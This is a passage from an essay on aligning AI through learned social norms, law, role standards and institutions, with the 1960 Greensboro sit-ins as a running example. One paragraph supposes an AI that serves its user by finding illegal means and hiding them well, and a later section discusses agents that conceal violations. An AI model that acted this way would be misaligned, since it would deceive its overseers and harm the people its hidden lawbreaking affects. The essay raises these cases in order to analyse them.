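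An AI that speeds up change can therefore meet Shah's condition only if it also helps people settle questions much faster, or if people limit how quickly they put it to use. Limiting its use seems safer where a mistake would be irreversible. A group could adopt a norm that no system may carry out a new kind of plan until people have considered it. Developers who followed this norm might lose business to those who ignored it, so someone would have to enforce it.

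### Law as a ready-made body of norms

Legislators can't foresee every case, so they often write broad standards, such as reasonableness, and leave courts to apply them. This makes law attractive as a source of norms for AI. Supporters of this approach cite law's large body of authoritative text, its records of how judges have applied that text to real events, and its rules for which authority prevails when two disagree. They also argue that democratic law has a better claim to represent a whole society than any ethical theory a company might choose.

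One suggestion was to allow an AI to take only actions that each have less than a 0.0001 probability of breaking any law. A limit of zero would be too strict, because the surest way never to break a law is to do nothing. But even the looser limit might not be safe, because a system that took 10,000 actions a day, each just under the limit, could break about one law a day.

Shah was sceptical of this suggestion. Nobody can write a program that clearly defines what breaks the law. Designers could train a system to recognise lawbreaking, but Shah saw no reason why this would be easier than training it to do what people want, which would be much more useful. If he asked someone to manage his paperclip factory, he would expect them to understand that they shouldn't kill anyone.

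A lawyer disagreed, arguing that law is probably more definite than human values and that a system able to follow one law could use the same skills to follow others. The lawyer also worried that a system that served its user but had no respect for the law might find illegal ways to help and hide them well, and that the user would have little reason to look closely. Shah thought that once people had solved alignment, they could hold users responsible and give the police capable AI systems too. If they instead relied on building obedience to the law into each system, users might look for one that was less strict about the law, as an employer might dismiss a chauffeur who refused to speed.

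Shah's scepticism is consistent with his essay on norms, which compared norm following only with ambitious value learning. He agreed that human values as a whole are harder to pin down than law. He disputed only the claim that it is easier to teach an AI to follow the law than to do what a particular person has in mind without deceiving or manipulating them.

Critics of the legal approach also argued that a very capable system would probably understand the law anyway, and the danger is that it wouldn't care about obeying it. They pointed out that law covers less than norms do, since it is usually legal to lie to a friend or make a child cry.

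The main weakness of courts in new situations is that they usually decide after the event. A system could try to predict what a jury would consider reasonable, as lawyers do for their clients, but its predictions would be least reliable for plans unlike anything that has come to court. Other laws require a decision in advance. In many countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it, and legislators could write that rule without knowing which medicines companies would invent. A similar rule for AI could cover plans that are recognisably new, as long as the regulators understood them. It would help less with the 50,000 letters, because somebody would first have to notice that writing to a councillor had become a new kind of activity.

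## Unjust norms and the choice of which norms to learn

Some norms are old, clear and well enforced, and still wrong. In 1959, staff at the lunch counter in the Woolworth's store in Greensboro, North Carolina, served white customers and refused Black ones. Almost everyone complied, and a Black customer who sat down anyway risked abuse or arrest. A machine that watched the counter would soon have learned the rule with any reasonable method of norm inference. Since 1964, federal law has forbidden American restaurants to turn people away because of their race, and few people would now defend the old practice.

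The objection to learning norms is that a group's reactions show what its norms are, but not whether they are right. This objection applies even to a machine that learns perfectly. In the lunch counter example, the machine has learned correctly, so more evidence would only make it more certain of the rule.

### Why bad norms can last

Norms can survive even when they do no good. In a 1992 mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how cultures evolve, people can sustain almost any rule if they punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. Wynn and colleagues draw the same conclusion from later work by Joseph Henrich and Boyd.

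Suppose a village has a rule, and each person loses 5 points a week by following it. The neighbours shun anyone who breaks it, and that person loses 20 points. A neighbour loses 1 point by shunning someone, but the others also shun any neighbour who refuses to join in. Each villager does best by following the rule and shunning those who don't. Everyone would be 5 points better off without the rule, but nobody can gain by dropping it alone.

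The same reasoning applies whether a rule forbids poisoning the well or teaching girls to read. A norm's survival is still some evidence in its favour if people could easily have changed it or left the group, but the people segregation harmed most could do neither without great hardship.

### Injustice with a machine's help

A waiter who dislikes a rule against serving someone may quietly serve them while the manager is out. Human enforcement has many gaps like this, and a machine that treats norms as constraints would close them. This strictness should keep the machine from taking over the town's water supply, but it also means the machine would follow the lunch counter's rule no matter what the customer needs.

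Learning people's preferences instead of norms doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that many social norms are oppressive and shape what people want, sometimes against their own interests. A woman who grew up where women don't study may sincerely say she doesn't want to. A machine that served her stated preference would help keep the norm in place.

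Adding up everyone's preferences can also lead to injustice. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under the usual axioms of rational choice, a machine that respects every unanimous preference must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Suppose 95 residents of a town each gain 1 point of utility from keeping five others out of the swimming pool, and the five lose 15 points each. With equal weights, the total is 95 − 75 = 20, so the machine keeps them out. Designers could refuse to count the pleasure of excluding people, but they would then be judging which preferences deserve weight.

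The injustice objection is therefore a reason not to treat existing norms as a complete guide to conduct, but it is a poor reason to return to ambitious value learning or to build machines that ignore norms. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that as such machines take over jobs from people, they may weaken the informal understandings that hold a society together. Many of those understandings protect weak people.

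### Whose norms the machine sees

A machine may also learn one group's norms and apply them to everyone. Developers often pay annotators to judge whether a model's answers are harmful, then give every judgment equal weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators don't notice certain forms of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm.

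Suppose one annotator in ten recognises a particular trope, three annotators judge each answer, and the majority decides. At least two of the three will recognise it only 2.8% of the time. With five annotators per answer, the figure falls to 0.9%. Adding more annotators per answer from the same population makes the result worse, because the majority's view becomes more likely to prevail.

One remedy is to choose annotators from the people the harm would affect most. If 80% of them recognise the trope, a majority vote among three of them will catch it about 90% of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. But that rule would have given a veto to a white customer who could not bear to share a lunch counter with Black customers, so somebody still has to decide which objections deserve the weight.

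Language models have already shown this problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites 2023 research by Santurkar and others, which found that training on human feedback moved language models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people. The models reflected the opinions of older and religious adults less well. Those models are now old, and the bias may have changed. A 2025 study surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of the models it tested.

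Observation is also biased, because people who depend on an employer or fear the police may hide their disapproval. A machine that learns from visible sanctions will learn best the norms of people who can safely punish others.

### How an assistant can hold values in place

Reform often begins when someone breaks a norm. On 1 February 1960, four Black students sat down at the Greensboro lunch counter, asked for service and stayed when the staff refused. Others joined them, similar protests spread to other cities, and the store began serving Black customers at the counter that July. A norm-following assistant might have declined to help plan the protest, and if machines had staffed the counter, the students could not have embarrassed or persuaded them.

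Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model a slower effect, in which personal AI assistants hold people to the values they used to have. Their assistants learn the values of individual users, not the norms of a group, but the users also influence each other and, in one version, their institutions. The simulations usually involve 1,000 people, each with an assistant. The model has three main variables:

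- E is the set of values that best suits present conditions.
- V is the set of values a user holds.
- M is the assistant's picture of the user's values.

Each is a list of 60 numbers, 40 for values that matter throughout society and 20 for values that matter only in particular communities. After each step, the assistant and the user change as follows:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + pull of neighbours + small random changes

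The learning rate λ sets how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. The user learns from experience at rate w, which moves V towards E. But the assistant acts on its picture, and a user who relies on the assistant is drawn back towards that picture with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", although it measures the assistant's influence on its user.

The table shows what the equations imply for one user with the default value of w, 0.05, leaving out neighbours and random changes. The lag is how far behind the user's values are when conditions change steadily.

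| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Lag behind steady change | Time to get halfway after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | any | 20 steps | 14 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 25 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 80 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 27 steps |
| 0.5 | 0 | keeps growing | never |

In the last row, the assistant never updates its picture, so after a sudden change the user moves 9% of the way to the new values and stops, which is lock-in in the strict sense. In the other rows, people eventually catch up if conditions stay the same for long enough, but they may never do so if another change comes first.

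The simulations fit this pattern. Recovery times after sudden changes rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one 150-step run with an extreme change, people with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly influential ones stayed far from the new values. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but the equations suggest that they would have slowly recovered in a longer run.

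Users may not notice the delay, because both they and the assistant have fallen behind, so the assistant seems to understand them well. Under steady change, the gap between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them depends only on the speed of change and on λ, not on how strongly the assistant influences the user. With the default settings, this gap is so small that users would rely on the assistant more than 99% of the time.

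In the version with institutions, E also moves towards the population's average values. If institutions respond at the same rate as people learn, society changes at 50% of the pace that outside pressures alone would produce, even without any influence from assistants. With α and λ both at 0.1, the pace falls to 33%, and raising α to 0.5 lowers it to 14%. People slow the change in their institutions, which then give people less reason to change.

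Tomašev and colleagues propose assistants that reduce their influence and learn faster when a user's values no longer suit conditions, which the model represents as E. But an assistant can't measure E directly, so designers would need a substitute. In the model, change toward E also counts as change in the right direction. If E had stood for the conditions of Greensboro in 1959, the students' values would have counted as a poor fit. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish improvement from harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights, and that attachment to old values could protect people from such changes.

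The model therefore shows how assistants could delay a change in values, but not whether the delay is bad. The size of the delay is also uncertain, because the researchers chose α instead of measuring it. The model includes small random changes but no reformers, so it leaves out what happens when an assistant refuses to help someone break a norm.

### Norms that may not be sustainable

A machine might avoid some bad human norms without any theory of justice if those norms would eventually collapse. Santos-Lang and Homan (2025) argue along these lines in *MAD Chairs*. They worry that machines will learn from people how the more intelligent treat the less intelligent, and will hoard control as people do. They try to show that hoarding control is a bad strategy.

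Their game resembles musical chairs. Suppose five players repeatedly and simultaneously choose among four buttons, and a player wins $10 by choosing a button that nobody else chose. At least two players must choose the same button, so no more than three can win a round. Under a caste norm, the three highest-ranked players each keep a button, while the other two share the last one and always lose. Under a turn-taking norm, players keep track of favours and reserve buttons for those the others owe most, so each player wins 60% of the time. Both norms pay out $30 a round and differ only in who gets the money.

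Santos-Lang and Homan prove that if players can only follow a caste or take turns, and they switch whenever this improves their total future winnings, everyone in effect ends up taking turns. The lowest player in the caste always loses, so that player would gain if everyone took turns. Once the lowest player switches, the next one up is at the bottom and has the same reason to switch.

A player who switches alone gains nothing in that round, so the proof works only if players foresee that the others will follow. The proof also leaves out punishment. Turn-taking pays the lowest player $6 a round on average, so if the players at the top could impose a penalty of more than $6 on anyone who tried taking turns, the lowest player would stay in the caste. Boyd and Richerson's result therefore applies here too, and it may help explain why real castes have lasted for centuries.

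Another difficulty is that players can win more often by conspiring than by taking turns. With three players and two buttons, each player wins a third of the rounds under turn-taking, but if two players conspire to spoil the third's choices, each of them wins half. Santos-Lang and Homan argue that the victim could fight back and that such conspiracies can backfire in larger groups, but their theorem covers only caste and turn-taking. In preliminary tests, all five language models they tried failed to play well, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended a caste. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

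Santos-Lang and Homan say their approach needs no decision about values. The proof needs none, but sustainability is a poor substitute for justice, because a cruel norm may last if enough people enforce it and a fair one may collapse. The argument gives an AI a reason not to copy a norm that its victims could abandon together and be better off, so it helps least when the victims have no power.

### Leaving reform to people

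Shah could accept most of this. He claimed only that following norms might be enough to avoid catastrophe, and he wanted people to stay in charge of the world's future. Americans kept the power to end segregation and eventually used it. A machine that had followed the norms of 1959 would have done wrong, but people could have retrained it once the norms changed.

This answer depends on who counts as "people". Suppose AI systems run a country's police, hiring and newspapers, and faithfully follow its norms, one of which bars a minority from politics. The country as a whole can still correct the systems, but the minority can't, and may never be able to if the systems leave no gaps in enforcement. By Shah's standard, an error is catastrophic when it takes away people's power to build something better, and this error takes that power away from the minority.

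Shah's proposal therefore needs a judgment about who must keep the power to object. This is a value judgment, though a much smaller one than ambitious value learning requires, so it narrows his claim without refuting it. A machine could follow most norms but refuse to help one group take away another's means of protest. It would then sometimes have to break a norm that the people around it enforce, so following norms would not be enough by itself.

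### Standards for roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would choose the norms differently. They want each AI system to meet a role standard, which says what the holder of a social role owes to others. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should help its user without assuming it knows what the user wants. If the user is choosing between two careers that are hard to compare, the assistant should explain the options without pretending to know which is better. It should let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm other people.

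They argue that developers already do something like this. When annotators compare two of a model's answers, they usually judge which one is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would personally like. Their choices are evidence about a standard for how assistants should behave.

The people affected would negotiate the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a broadly contractualist view, in which a standard has to be justified to each person on grounds nobody can reasonably reject. For example, most users might enjoy a model that could reproduce copyrighted short stories, but copyright holders could reasonably object and might deserve a veto. This test rules out the lunch counter's rule, since nobody could have justified it to the customers it excluded. It also protects the five people at the swimming pool, however many others want them out.

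People may not agree on which norms a machine should learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it could follow the norms people would hypothetically agree to, which would also take less work than negotiating every detail. Where a system hardly affects anyone outside the group using it, groups that disagree could each use their own norms. They also expect people to agree on some minimum safety standards, because general principles are easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome.

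These replies work for an assistant's tone of voice, but less well where people have to share something. Segregationists wanted separate arrangements for each group. A hypothetical agreement also depends on what the parties to it consider reasonable, and in 1959 many white residents thought their position entirely reasonable. In real negotiations, stronger parties can hold out for better terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that fair standards will need political institutions as well as technical work.

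The word "reasonably" therefore brings value judgments back into the proposal. These judgments concern what people in a role owe each other, and developers can make them without deciding how the whole future should go, so the proposal is still much narrower than ambitious value learning. But it changes Shah's idea considerably, because a machine can't find such standards just by watching what people punish. For example, a machine that had learned the waiter's role by watching waiters in Greensboro would have learned to refuse to serve the students.

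### Appropriateness as convention

In their 2024 theory of appropriateness, Joel Leibo and colleagues treat appropriate behaviour as convention that people enforce with sanctions. What counts as appropriate can differ between friends and colleagues, and from one country to another. They also reject the expectation that people's values would converge if everyone reasoned well enough. In work from 2025, they compare progress to sewing a patchwork quilt. On this view, designers should make an AI fit the community it is in rather than look for one standard to give every machine.

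The model by Tomašev and colleagues offers some support for keeping local differences, although it is not fully independent of the theory of appropriateness, since Osindero worked on both. Suppose one group does best with a value of +1 and another with −1. In a connected society where everyone is pulled strongly enough towards their neighbours' values, both groups end up at 0, which suits neither. A developer's single list of principles can have a similar effect by pulling every group towards the same point.

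However, a theory that defines what is appropriate by what people sanction gives no basis for calling a community's sanctions wrong. White residents of Greensboro had a coherent set of conventions, and the students' behavior was inappropriate under them. Defenders could reply that the theory explains how norms work, and that people can still argue about which ones to change. On this account, reformers succeed by changing what others are willing to punish.

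That reply works well as description, but a machine at the counter has to act while people are still arguing. Its designers must decide whether its community is the store, the city or the country, and whether Black residents' disapproval counts as much as white residents'. In 1964 the country overruled the restaurants that still turned Black customers away. Whether designers give the wider community priority or let each town decide, they are making a judgment about values. This does not refute the theory, but designers can use it to choose which norms to learn only after someone has drawn the boundaries between communities and set limits on what each may do to its members.

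### Institutions that machines can read

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) focuses on the institutions that settle norms rather than the norms themselves. It defines a classification institution as anything that determines which behaviour is punishable in a group, whether a court, a legislature or just the way neighbours talk about each other. It argues that a machine should be able to read these institutions, follow their decisions as they change and help to uphold them.

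Suppose an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local politician tells it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. A trade association could set up what Hadfield and colleagues call a Model Specification Institution, whose members promise that their agents will ignore political pressure. When a case is unclear, the agent could ask a human jury, or a program that predicts what the jury would say. A state could run a similar body for matters that a community doesn't leave to private choice.

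Hadfield and colleagues distinguish an agent that predicts and avoids punishment from one that follows the rules even when nobody would punish it for breaking them. They measure the second by counting how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would if it followed the group's rules. This guards against an agent that hides its violations. But an agent at a segregated lunch counter would get a perfect score by turning away every Black customer, even when nobody would have noticed it serving them.

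The underlying theory of social order doesn't depend on what the rules require, but Hadfield and colleagues add that the institutions should be democratic. They mean that the institutions should respect the equal worth and dignity of all and answer to the people they govern. This explicit value judgment limits the proposal to societies whose institutions meet that standard. Someone has to decide which ones do, including in cases like the American South in 1960, which held elections but kept many Black citizens from voting.

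According to Hadfield and colleagues, one advantage of legal institutions is that they can change the rules without destroying social order, as when laws made businesses serve customers of all races. But the students broke the rule four years before Congress outlawed it. Hadfield and colleagues do want machines to distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from an ordinary failure to follow it. A machine that could do so would recognise that the students were challenging the rule, but it would still need a reason to support them or leave them alone. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests giving agents a capacity for contractualist reasoning, which could supply such a reason but would again require a view of what people can fairly ask of each other.

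The riskiest part of the agenda is the proposal that machines also punish rule-breakers, for instance by refusing to do business with firms that break the law. Hadfield and colleagues fear that otherwise, as machines replace human business partners, people will have less reason to obey democratic laws. But during the Greensboro sit-ins, such machines might have refused to sell the students bus tickets or print their leaflets. Developers could reduce this risk by having machines follow the rules themselves but leave most punishment to people, who can choose not to punish when they think a rule is wrong.
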